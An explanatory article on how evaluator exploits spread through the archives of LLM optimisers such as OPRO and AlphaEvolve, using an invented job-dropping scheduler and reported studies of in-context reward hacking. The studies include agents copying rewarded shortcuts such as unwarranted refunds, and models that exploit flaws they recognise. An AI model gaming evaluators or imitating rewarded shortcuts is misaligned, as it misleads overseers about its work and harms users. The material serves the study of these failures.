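# How scored examples in an LLM optimiser's prompt spread evaluator exploits

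## How past candidates and their scores return to the prompt

An LLM optimiser is a program that searches for solutions to a problem by repeatedly prompting a large language model (LLM). It scores each solution automatically and includes a selection of earlier solutions, usually with their scores, in later prompts. Researchers have used this method to improve prompts for other language models, find mathematical constructions and design scheduling rules for data centres. It suits problems whose answers a computer can grade, because a run may produce thousands of solutions, too many to grade by hand.

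A *candidate* is a solution that the model proposes and the program scores, such as a piece of code, a prompt, or a pair of numbers. The *evaluator* is the automatic procedure that computes the score. The program stores past candidates and their scores in an *archive*, which it uses to build the next prompt. The model responds with new candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the program adds them to the archive. This cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising.

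The model's internal weights usually stay fixed throughout the search. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) built FunSearch on such a frozen model, as they describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *ThetaEvolve* that AlphaEvolve, a later and larger system from Google DeepMind, never updates its model either, though their own system can train the model while the search runs. A model with fixed weights keeps no memory of earlier rounds, so whatever the search has found by round 100 reaches it in round 101 only as text taken from the archive.

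*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation that fits most of these systems. At round t, the archive A_t holds past candidates x_i with their scores y_i. The program draws a subset S_t from the archive and assembles a prompt P_t from a fixed task description and a changing context. The model then samples a new candidate x_(t+1) from a distribution q(· | P_t, S_t), and the evaluator computes y_(t+1) = E(x_(t+1)). The scores affect which past candidates the program draws, and in many systems they also appear next to those candidates in the prompt.

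### One step of OPRO

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a simple version of the loop called OPRO, for Optimization by PROmpting. In their main experiments, the candidates were short instructions, such as "Let's think step by step", that help another model solve reasoning problems, including grade-school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset. They call the text given to the optimising model the *meta-prompt*, to distinguish it from the candidate prompts.

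The meta-prompt lists the 20 best instructions found so far in ascending order of accuracy, each with its accuracy rounded to a whole number. The rest of the meta-prompt consists of three example problems picked at random from the training set, a statement that higher scores indicate "better quality", and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

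The program sends the meta-prompt to the model eight times, with enough randomness in the sampling that the replies differ. A second model, the scorer, uses each new instruction to answer a fixed sample of about 260 GSM8K training problems, and the share of right answers becomes the instruction's score. The program adds the eight new instructions to the history, sorts it again, and puts the top 20 in the next meta-prompt, so a strong batch can replace two-fifths of the list in a single step. A run lasts 200 steps by default.

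One run began with the instruction "Let's solve the problem", which had a training accuracy of 60.5%, and reached 78.2% by step 6 with "Let's do the math!". Yang and colleagues noticed that after the model finds one much better instruction, it sometimes takes several steps for the accuracy of the whole batch to jump. They suggest that the model first writes more instructions similar to the good one, which push weaker entries out of the meta-prompt, and that all eight replies improve together once only strong entries remain. Yang and colleagues offer this to explain how the search succeeds, but the mechanism would work the same way if the good instruction had got its score by exploiting the evaluator.

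The model also does not need to know what the score measures. In a small test on linear regression, Yang and colleagues withheld the formula and showed the model only pairs of numbers (w, b) and the value each pair produced, where lower was better. When the values fell from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 tended to continue the trend by proposing (8, 4).

An invented example shows the format, with four entries instead of twenty and short descriptions in place of the code. The task is to write a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs on which machine and when. The 100 jobs add up to 152 machine-minutes of work and run on four machines. The evaluator starts a clock, runs the scheduler, stops the clock when the last machine falls idle, and awards 100 points minus the elapsed minutes.

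```
Task: write a scheduler that runs all 100 jobs on up to four machines.
Below are earlier schedulers with their scores, lowest first.
Higher scores are better.
```

scheduler: use two machines; take jobs in order of arrival
score: 23

scheduler: use three machines; take jobs in order of arrival
score: 48

scheduler: use four machines; take jobs in order of arrival
score: 59

scheduler: use four machines; take the longest jobs first
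score: 62

Write a new scheduler that differs from those above
and has a score as high as possible.
```

A reader who knew nothing about scheduling could still pick up the pattern: more machines help, and so does taking the long jobs first.

### Parents and archive examples

OPRO shows the model a ranked list of the best past candidates with their scores. Systems that evolve code show fewer candidates because each one is longer, and they choose them partly at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring ones.

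A FunSearch prompt normally contains two past programs and looks like an unfinished source file. In one application, the programs are versions of a function called "priority", which ranks points for a simple algorithm to add to a growing set. The weaker version comes first as priority_v0, the stronger follows as priority_v1, and the file ends with the header of priority_v2, whose body the model writes. The version numbers indicate the ranking, and the natural continuation is a function that improves on v1 as v1 improved on v0. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two programs worked better than one, with diminishing returns beyond two. They argue that several programs let the model spot patterns across them and generalise.

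To choose the two programs, FunSearch first groups programs that have the same scores on every test input. It draws a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a temperature, and then draws a program from that group, favouring short ones. A low T concentrates the draw on the highest-scoring groups. FunSearch lowers T as the population grows and resets it at regular intervals, so the search repeatedly moves from sampling widely to favouring the highest scores.

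*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) changed what the model has to do with past programs. Its loop draws one *parent*, the past candidate that the model must edit, and several "inspirations" that it may only look at. An *archive example* is any past candidate that appears in a prompt, usually with its score, and the inspirations are the clearest case. A candidate's *lineage* is the chain of parents leading back to the starting program.

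The white paper prints an abbreviated prompt for an image classification task. The section headed "Prior programs" shows an earlier network with an average score of 0.513, introduced as one of several that "performed well on the task at hand". The parent follows under "Current program", with an average score of 0.624. In its reply, the model briefly argues for enlarging the network, then gives its changes as search-and-replace blocks, each containing the exact lines to remove and their replacements. It doubles the number of network blocks from three to six and swaps one training algorithm for another. The optimiser applies these edits to the parent, and every line that the model leaves alone passes into the child unchanged.

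In OPRO and FunSearch, the model writes each new instruction or function body from scratch, so a feature of an old candidate recurs only if the model writes it again. Edit-based systems such as AlphaEvolve keep the parent's features unless the model removes them, although AlphaEvolve can also request a complete rewrite when the code is short.

Later systems have mostly kept the pattern of one parent plus a few examples. *OpenEvolve* (2025), an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, appeared within days of the AlphaEvolve white paper, and many research groups now build on it. Prompts in Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) combine a parent with top-scoring programs and a few random ones from the archive. Each program's code comes with its performance metrics and, where the evaluator supplies it, written feedback.

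ShinkaEvolve offers several rules for choosing the parent. One ranks the programs by score and gives rank r a probability proportional to r^(−α). With four programs and α = 1, the best becomes the parent 48% of the time and the worst 12%; with α = 2, these chances are about 70% and 4%. At α = 0, all have an equal chance. Another rule also lowers the chances of programs that already have many children.

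Periodically, ShinkaEvolve also has a model summarise recent programs, identify the strategies that successful ones share, and turn them into recommendations for later prompts. A feature can therefore appear in a prompt as advice even when none of the programs shown there has it.

Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, and its documentation describes a similar arrangement. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, the problem description, code and previous programs can together take up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) before quality suffers. The evaluator can return diagnostic text with its scores, and the service automatically adds this text to future prompts. The service also varies its own instructions between generations to keep the model from falling into repetitive patterns.

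Most of these systems divide the archive to preserve variety. *Islands* are sub-populations that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange candidates. FunSearch takes both programs in a prompt from the same island. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

*MAP-Elites* divides an archive into cells by chosen features, such as code complexity, and keeps the best candidate in each cell. OpenEvolve uses such cells within each island, and adds a new program to its cell if the cell is empty or the program outscores the one already there.

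OpenEvolve also caps the total number of programs. Wang and colleagues report a cap of 70, which they raised to 10,000 in ThetaEvolve. When the total exceeds the cap, the software deletes the lowest-scoring programs and always keeps the highest-scoring one.

### An exploit enters the archive

All of these arrangements use the score as a measure of how well a candidate does the task. An *exploit* is a feature of a candidate that raises its score through a flaw in the evaluator without making the candidate better at the intended task.

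The invented scheduler evaluator has such a flaw. It measures how soon the machines fall idle and never counts the jobs. Suppose that one of the next candidates takes the longest jobs first and drops any job still waiting after one minute. Real schedulers often have time limits, so the model may well propose this without any aim of cheating. The four longest jobs start at once and take up to six minutes; the other 96 never run. The clock stops after six minutes and the candidate receives 94 points. If the meta-prompt has room for four entries, its next version reads:

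```
Task: write a scheduler that runs all 100 jobs on up to four machines.
Below are earlier schedulers with their scores, lowest first.
Higher scores are better.
```

scheduler: use three machines; take jobs in order of arrival
score: 48

scheduler: use four machines; take jobs in order of arrival
score: 59

scheduler: use four machines; take the longest jobs first
score: 62

scheduler: use four machines; take the longest jobs first;
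           drop any job still waiting after one minute
score: 94

Write a new scheduler that differs from those above
and has a score as high as possible.
```

The two-machine scheduler is no longer in the prompt. The exploit comes last, just before the request for a new candidate, and leads by 32 points. Judging by the scores, dropping jobs now looks like by far the best idea. A careful reader could object that the task calls for all 100 jobs, and a capable model has the information to make the same objection. But the contradiction is easy to see only because this candidate is one sentence long, and AlphaEvolve's candidates can run to hundreds of lines.

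Valid schedulers will not displace the entry either. Four machines need at least 38 minutes for 152 machine-minutes of work, so no scheduler that runs every job can score above 62, and the search had already reached that score. Only another exploit can outrank the first. OpenEvolve's rule of always keeping the highest scorer would also preserve the flawed candidate until another candidate beat it or a person deleted it.

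Real exploits can be just as small. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to search for ways of shrinking the KV cache, the store of intermediate results that a language model builds up as it reads a text. Each candidate chose which parts of the cache to keep, and the evaluator tested how well the model still answered questions. One edit deleted the few characters of code that limited the selection to the allowed size, so the candidate kept everything and received an artificially high score. Poudel and colleagues blamed the evaluator, which had not enforced the limit strictly enough, and made it stricter. Google Cloud warns of a milder case, in which the model deletes comments because the evaluator rewards simple code and measures simplicity by counting characters.

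The evaluator is also the part of the system that each user has to supply. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's use on mathematical problems, describes it as typically provided by the user. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* states that the service supplies the models, the database and the prompt sampler, and that the customer is responsible for the evaluator. ThetaEvolve's description of the preparatory work calls for an "unhackable" evaluator, which is hard to write. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or return invalid output, but an exploit normally passes that filter because it runs properly and returns output that the evaluator accepts.

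Once an exploit is in the archive, an edit-based system can pass it on in two ways. If the flawed candidate is the parent, its children inherit the exploit unless an edit removes it. If the candidate appears only as an archive example, the model has to copy the exploit into a different program. Selection also helps the exploit spread in both cases, because high-scoring candidates enter more prompts and survive longer. Counting the programs in an archive that carry an exploit is therefore not enough to determine how much the examples in the prompt contributed.

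ThetaEvolve has an optional setting that shows the model the parent program but no other past programs, which Wang and colleagues introduced mainly to shorten the prompt. An exploit can then still pass from parent to child, and selection still favours it, but the model cannot copy it from other programs. Running the same flawed evaluator with and without those programs in the prompt would help distinguish imitation of other examples from inheritance through the parent.

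## Why the model imitates examples that scored well

A new scheduler that drops jobs, like the 94-point one in the invented example, could have acquired the dropping rule in three ways. In *inheritance*, the model edits a parent that already contains the rule and keeps it. In *imitation*, the model copies the rule from another program in the prompt. In *inference*, the model infers from the scores what the evaluator rewards and does more of it, whether or not any earlier program dropped jobs.

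The routes need different fixes. Taking the archive examples out of the prompt, as ThetaEvolve can, does not stop a new program inheriting from its parent, and a model that sees the parent's score can still draw conclusions from it.

### One exploit by three routes

In an example of inheritance, the parent is the 94-point scheduler itself, and the model replies with a single edit that changes the job order from longest first to shortest first. The child still contains the dropping rule, though the rule may not have influenced the model's edit at all.

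To illustrate imitation, suppose the parent is a valid scheduler that takes jobs in order of arrival on four machines and scores 59. The prompt also includes the 94-point scheduler as an archive example. This time the model's edit adds a line to the parent that drops any job still waiting after one minute.

The model can infer the exploit without seeing a flawed example. The valid schedulers took 77, 52, 41 and 38 minutes and scored 23, 48, 59 and 62, so the score is 100 minus the minutes. A model that can estimate those times from the code, or that receives them as feedback, can find the formula and notice that it ignores the number of completed jobs. It can then write a scheduler that drops all 100 jobs at the start and scores 100. A flawed example makes this easier because the model only has to cut the one-minute limit to zero.

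| Route | What the child looks like | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | It has the parent's dropping rule, word for word, outside the model's edit | A clean parent |
| Imitation | The model's edit contains the rule, in much the same form as an archive example | A valid program in place of that example |
| Inference | It skips jobs in a way that may match no example, such as dropping all 100 at the start | Hiding the scores and any feedback based on them |

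An operator who logs the model's replies can recognise inheritance because the flawed line does not appear in the model's edits. Imitation and inference are harder to tell apart, because a model may use the scores to choose which example to copy. Giving the flawed example an arbitrary detail that hardly affects its score, such as a time limit of 61 seconds instead of 60, would help. Children with the same 61-second limit very probably copied the example.

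Shuffling the scores among the examples would show whether they affect what the model copies. If the model copies the dropping rule into children just as often when the rule carries a score of 23, it is continuing the text regardless of the scores. If it copies the rule less often, the score was part of the reason for copying it.

Complete rewrites blur the line between inheritance and imitation, because even the parent's flaw then reaches the child only if the model copies it.

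Similar candidates are weak evidence for any one explanation of why the model imitates its examples. In *TurboEvolve*, a system built on OpenEvolve, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note that repeated calls with similar parents and inspirations can return near-duplicate programs. They attribute this to each call having no access to what the others produced, and ask the model for several distinct candidates in one reply. But the duplicates could come from the similar parents, the similar inspirations or both.

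A case from production looks more like inference. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a prompt revision that adopted vocabulary that a judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. But Wahi points out that an optimiser can exploit a weakness without representing it, by keeping whatever scores highest. A revision that used this vocabulary by chance would also have been kept, so the result alone cannot show that the model inferred what the judge would score highly.

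### How a model copies from its prompt

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most of its training consists of predicting the next token in existing documents, which are full of repetition. A name that appears once in a news story tends to appear again, and if three functions in a source file open with the same check, the fourth probably will too. To predict such text well, a model has to learn to find patterns earlier in the text and continue them.

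Transformers, the networks behind most current LLMs, do this through *attention*, which lets each step draw on earlier text and give more weight to the relevant parts. Researchers have found parts of the attention mechanism, called induction heads, that perform a simple form of copying. When the text reaches a token that has occurred before, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If an earlier scheduler contains `if job.wait > 60: drop(job)` and the new one has reached `if job.wait`, the head makes `> 60` more likely. Models can also match text that is similar but not identical, so the new scheduler may contain the same rule with different variable names.

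Repetition strengthens the pattern partly because each further occurrence is another place the model can attend to, and all of them make the same continuation more likely.

Imitation also has a statistical basis, since a feature that keeps recurring is usually there on purpose. Someone reading schedulers from one company might wonder whether its programmers follow a convention of dropping late jobs. The reader starts with a 5% chance that they do, and assumes that 10% of schedulers would drop late jobs without a convention. Seeing one scheduler with the rule raises the chance of a convention to 34%, a second raises it to 84%, and a third to 98%. A language model does not do this calculation explicitly, but training on next-token prediction rewards behaviour that roughly agrees with it.

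The sum treats each scheduler as separate evidence. When three programs in an archive share an exploit, it may have arisen by accident in one and been copied into the other two, so the repetition is much weaker evidence than it would be among independent programs.

The *copying rate* is the probability that a new candidate carries a feature, given how many archive examples in its prompt carry it. Both arguments suggest that the rate rises as more of the examples carry the feature, but only experiments can show how steeply. The steepness may differ between models and between features.

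Copying explains why features recur, but not why a model would favour the features of high-scoring examples. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, prove that even a very small network can learn to do this. Their network has one layer of simplified attention. It reads a history of past actions and their rewards, then chooses the next action. They train it on histories produced by a learning algorithm and show that, under certain conditions on the training data, the ideal trained network makes the same choices as the algorithm for any history.

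In its simplest form, the algorithm gives action a, after t rounds, a preference of

s(a) = (c/t) × Σ (r − λ)

The sum runs over the earlier rounds that used action a. Here r is the reward in each round, λ is a fixed deduction that discourages overused actions, and c sets how strongly the history counts. Apart from a small allowance for random exploration, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(s(a)).

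We can apply the formula to the four-entry scheduler prompt by treating "run every job" and "drop late jobs" as the two actions, dividing the scores by 100, and setting λ = 0.5 and c = 20 for illustration. The three valid entries, with rewards of 0.48, 0.59 and 0.62, contribute 0.19 to the sum for running every job. The exploit, with a reward of 0.94, contributes 0.44 to the sum for dropping late jobs. This gives a 78% chance that the next scheduler drops late jobs. If another job-dropping scheduler with the same score replaces the weakest valid entry, the chance rises to 97%. Score and repetition reinforce each other because each appearance of the exploit adds its reward again. The formula also has no term for whether the reward was deserved.

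Commercial LLMs are far larger than this network, and their makers do not train them mainly on histories of this kind. The proof therefore shows that attention can learn from scored examples, but not that any particular model does. In OPRO's regression test, GPT-4 continued a falling sequence of values without being given the formula behind them, which suggests that large models can do something similar.

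### Stored errors that return

Imitation is easier to see in LLM agents with a memory than in optimisers. Such an agent stores a record of each task it carries out. For a new task, it retrieves records of similar past tasks and puts them in its prompt as examples. It has no parent program to edit, so it can't repeat an old mistake just by leaving existing code unchanged.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned the path of a car, and the third identified attacks in network traffic. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more closely the agent's output resembled the outputs stored with them. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*, and also saw it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

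The effect of imitation depended on what the memory contained. The health-records agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 records, 13.0% when it also stored every new result, right or wrong, and 38.9% when it stored only results that matched the known answer. The driving agent's success rate was 40.5% with a fixed memory, 32.5% when it stored everything, and 50.9% when it stored only good results. The network agent scored about 60% with a fixed memory or when it stored everything, and 63.3% when it stored only good results.

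These comparisons change both the number of records and their quality. To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues ran a further test on the driving agent. The agent retrieved the same past tasks, but they replaced its stored paths with the correct ones. It performed better almost immediately, and the gap widened during the run where the agent had been storing everything. Bad paths in the prompt had led the agent to produce more bad paths, which it then stored as examples for later tasks.

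This is close to a controlled test of imitation because only the content of the examples changed. But the stored errors were ordinary mistakes with no high score attached, so the test cannot show whether a high score makes copying more likely.

A recent test on a newer model found a smaller effect. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-Next attempt 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated environment of apps and users. The model received written rules for the tasks, versions of those rules with an incorrect procedure, or no rules. It succeeded on 40% of tasks with correct rules, 20% with incorrect ones and 23% with none. The difference between incorrect rules and no rules is a single task, so most of the harm came from not having a correct rule.

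The same researchers describe how an error might return after someone deletes it. A stored rule affects what the agent does, and the agent stores a record of its actions. When it later draws general lessons from those records, it may write the same bad rule again. In most of six settings, rules descended from a harmful rule were harmful more often than other rules. A rule counted as harmful if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it. Hard tasks could also produce this pattern, so the link is only a correlation.

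ShinkaEvolve's periodic summaries of successful programs could bring back an exploit in a similar way after the original candidate has left the archive.

### Records that carry a rating

*Reward hacking* means raising a measured reward by exploiting gaps in the measure instead of doing the intended task better. Researchers had mostly studied it during training, when rewards change a model's weights. In 2024, Pan and colleagues, and McKee-Reid and colleagues in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, drew attention to *in-context reward hacking*, which doesn't change the weights. The model repeatedly revises its output in response to feedback in the prompt, and the revisions come to exploit flaws in that feedback.

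*COBALT* (2026), a study of models that write code over several turns, deliberately included wrong test cases in the feedback, so a model with a correct program had to keep it despite a failed test. Even the latest models in the study often changed the correct program instead, and training on examples with faulty feedback prevented only some of these cases.

In such a conversation, the exploit may affect only one answer. Wahi contrasts this with a prompt or memory that the system reuses, where one misleading entry can influence a whole class of later answers. An optimiser's archive is this kind of reused memory, and every entry in it has a score.

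*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiments on stored ratings. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of an agent's past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In the histories, a shortcut had received good feedback. For instance, a service agent might have earned good ratings by giving refunds, and the new request would come from a customer who had not asked for one.

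Without the histories, none of the seven models tested did anything that the judges rated unsafe, a label that covered acting against the interests of the user or the business. With the histories, leading models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person who had been shot and advised them to breathe deeply.

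Shao and colleagues also let an agent build its own history over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. They found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. They conclude that the agent learned from this one event to connect refunds with ratings. This is plausible, but confirming it would take further runs without that rating.

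*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the 40-case design on 11 newer models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for four of them, first without and then with the stored histories.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
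| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In customer service, 10 of the 11 models went from 0% or 10% to at least 90%. The sales figures are less informative because most models already behaved badly there without a history. The 40 cases are split across four fields, so one case changes a field's percentage by about ten points.

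Both experiments show that scored records in the prompt can change what a model does while its weights stay fixed. A model that gives a refund may be imitating the last few records, or it may have inferred that refunds get good ratings. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each history contained both the action and its rating. The histories were also written to make the shortcut attractive, whereas an optimiser's archive contains whatever the search has found.

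### Whether a capable model would decline

A capable model may leave the rule out because dropping jobs conflicts with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's row of zeros shows that at least one model can avoid copying highly rated shortcuts in this kind of test.

The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did less well with stored code in another experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Each agent wrote a small software tool for one task and stored it, then received a similar task in which security mattered and could reuse the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused a stored tool with an unsafe result in 40% of 25 cases. The rates for the 11 models ran from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Reusing one's own earlier code is closer to program search than answering a customer is, although these unsafe results were security flaws and did not involve cheating an evaluator.

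General ability does not predict resistance well. In the 2025 test, Shao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible of the seven models and GPT-5 the least, though both were among the strongest models of the time. The type of training may matter more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a benchmark on which the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning (training by reward). *EvalSafetyGap* treats the gap as suggestive evidence about the effect of that training, and warns against attributing such differences to model size.

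A model can also recognise a flaw in its evaluator and still exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured recognition and exploitation separately in models trained on a flawed reward. One score, from 0 to 1, measured how well direct questions could draw out a model's understanding of the evaluator, and the other was the share of attempts in which the model exploited the flaw. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.65 for understanding and exploited the flaw in 45% to 50% of attempts. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has had further training to follow instructions and behave safely, had the highest understanding score, 0.82, but its exploit rate was 48%, within the base models' range.

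A model may also overlook a flaw that it could find if asked. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused 7.3% of the projects and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 2.7%. When the agents were told to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones, those rates rose to 69.0% and 68.5% respectively. Unless the agents had also started refusing harmless projects, they could already detect most of the hidden code but had not checked for it. An optimiser's prompt usually asks for a higher score, so a model reading the archive may never examine how the best example got its points.

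More general warnings have had smaller effects. In the rating experiments, Shao and colleagues added a note that the stored memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently. The average share of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. They also tried this approach on a coding agent whose refusal rate for harmful requests had dropped from 99.4% to 54.4% after it accumulated strategies from past work. The rate rose only to 66.9%. In the 2026 repetition, a warning in the prompt also generally lowered the unsafe rates, but the paper described its effect as "highly limited".

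A single sentence in a prompt can greatly change the behaviour of a model that has learned to respond to it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also tamper with the test that checked their answers. During training, the prompt ended with a sentence promising that the test would pass if the model made no errors, and the models exploited the loophole almost every time. When the researchers removed that sentence after training, both models they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, almost stopped using the exploit. They could still cheat, but whether they did depended on the prompt. A high-scoring exploit among the archive examples might act as a similar cue, though this experiment did not test that.

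Explicit bans are limited in practice because whoever writes one has to know the exploit. *Countdown-Code* tested bans that name the test file and the checking function that the model must leave alone. Someone who knew that the scheduler evaluator ignores unfinished jobs could add "do not drop any jobs" to the prompt, but could just as well change the evaluator to count them.

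## How order and displayed scores change what is copied

The designer of an optimiser's prompt chooses which archive examples to include and how to present them. The same programs can appear best first, best last or in random order, with exact scores, rough scores or none. Experiments on older models found that these choices affect how well the search goes. There is less direct evidence on how they affect what the model copies.

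### OPRO's tests of order and scores

Yang and colleagues tested both choices in OPRO. PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, wrote the instructions, and text-bison, another Google model, used them to answer questions. The questions came from GSM8K and from a sports task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. They ran each setting three times.

In the first test, the meta-prompt listed past instructions from lowest to highest score, from highest to lowest, or in random order. Ascending order gave better final accuracy than the other two and reached it sooner. Yang and colleagues suggest that instructions near the end of the meta-prompt affect the output more, a tendency they connect to *recency bias* in language models.

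The second test kept the ascending order and changed only the scores. The meta-prompt showed each accuracy as a whole number, sorted the accuracies into 20 bands, or left them out. Yang and colleagues found that showing scores helped the search. They think the scores help the model judge how much the past instructions differ in quality, so it proposes better new ones that are "similar to the best ones" in the list. This is their interpretation, since their graphs plot accuracy and don't measure how closely new instructions resemble earlier ones.

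These tests used the pre-trained version of PaLM 2-L, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Such a model only continues text, which may make it unusually sensitive to the last few lines of the prompt. The result may not carry over to the instruction-following models that optimisers use now.

If recency bias explains the result, ascending order should speed up the spread of an exploit as much as that of a good idea. It puts a top-scoring exploit at the end of the list, where the exploit has the most influence on the next candidate. This is an inference, since the OPRO tests did not involve a known exploit.

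### Recency or a trend to continue

*Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (Lange, Tian and Tang, 2024) reports a similar effect of order with numbers instead of instructions. The paper's system, EvoLLM, prompts a model with five earlier rounds of the search, with five solutions each, sorted from worst to best, and the model proposes where to search next. EvoLLM did substantially worse when the rounds and solutions were in random order, whereas the conventional evolution strategies it imitates give the same answer in any order. Choosing at random which past solutions to include made little difference.

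The tests used GPT-4 and a small PaLM model on two standard mathematical functions. Hiding the scores also made GPT-4 perform worse.

Recency bias could explain this, but so could the trend of improving scores. Lange and colleagues suggest that a sequence of clear improvements makes it easier for a model to infer a pattern and continue it. Newer models also seem to follow trends. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro received only the limits of the search and a history of their own proposals with the resulting losses. The paper describes the typical path as greedy and close to a straight line, so that the search either finishes quickly or commits to a poor direction.

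Recency bias and trend continuation would lead a model to copy an exploit differently. In the invented scheduler archive, the last two entries differ only in the rule that drops jobs after one minute. A model with a recency bias would tend to copy that rule unchanged, while a model that continues the trend might write a scheduler that drops jobs after 30 seconds.

OPRO's three orders cannot separate the effect of putting the best instruction last from the effect of a rising trend in scores, because only ascending order has both. A fourth order, with the best instruction last and the others shuffled, could separate them. If it worked as well as ascending order, the last position would matter more than the trend.

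### Five candidates in three orders

A small calculation shows how much order could matter. Suppose the prompt holds five schedulers from the invented example, with scores of 23, 48, 59, 62 and 94, and the last one is the exploit. Suppose also that the model borrows an idea from one of them, and that each entry has 70% of the influence of the entry after it. The 70% is an assumption for illustration.

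The five positions then have weights of 0.24, 0.34, 0.49, 0.70 and 1. Dividing each weight by the total, 2.77, gives the chance that the model borrows from that position.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Chance of borrowing from the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the position | 9% | 12% | 18% | 25% | 36% | |
| Lowest score first | 23 | 48 | 59 | 62 | **94** | 36% |
| Highest score first | **94** | 62 | 59 | 48 | 23 | 9% |
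| One random order | 59 | **94** | 23 | 62 | 48 | 12% |

Moving the exploit from the end of the list to the start cuts its influence to about a quarter, with no change to the archive.

The calculation so far ignores the scores. If a displayed score of 94 tripled the exploit's weight, its chance of being copied would be 63% with the lowest score first, 22% with the highest first, and 30% in the random order shown. Even in the weakest position, the exploit would have slightly more than an equal share of 20%.

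Reversing the list helps only if the model favours the end. If it favours the beginning to the same degree, the top and bottom rows of influence swap, and putting the highest score first gives the exploit 36%. Some models favour both ends over the middle, and for these any sorted list puts the top scorer in a strong position.

Reshuffling the list for every prompt gives each entry an average share of 20%, whichever positions the model favours, before any effect of the scores. This may slow the search, since random order did worse than ascending order in OPRO.

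Order probably matters differently when the model edits a parent program. The AlphaEvolve white paper's sample prompt puts the parent after the other programs, so a recency bias would lead the model to favour the parent. If the parent contains no exploit, that bias could make the model less likely to copy one from the archive examples.

### Telling the model the wrong order

In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the benefit of a sorted list while reducing the copying. Their method evolves prompts together with the instructions for changing them. In preliminary experiments, the model was more likely to write prompts similar to those later in the list.

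One of Promptbreeder's methods for producing new prompts lists the old ones in ascending order of score, under a heading that labels the order as descending. The model also reads that the next entry, which it is about to write, is the best and resembles the last entry more than the first. Fernando and colleagues say they "lied" to the model because otherwise its new prompt was too similar to the last one listed. They write that the contradiction appears to make the new prompts more diverse, but give no figure for the size of the effect.

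The false heading may work by counteracting the advantage the last entry gets from its position. It marks that entry as the worst, so a model that follows the heading will give more weight to the earlier entries. This is unlikely to work if the scores are visible, because a list that runs from 23 to 94 is plainly not in descending order.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the same trick with GPT-3.5 in *PhaseEvo*, a system later renamed SEE, so that the model would consider low-scoring prompts as well as the best one. They also tested several ways of producing new prompts, applying each one 100 times. Combining several old prompts led to improvements more often than paraphrasing one or revising it in response to errors. But this test did not compare a false heading with a true one, so it cannot show what the false heading contributed.

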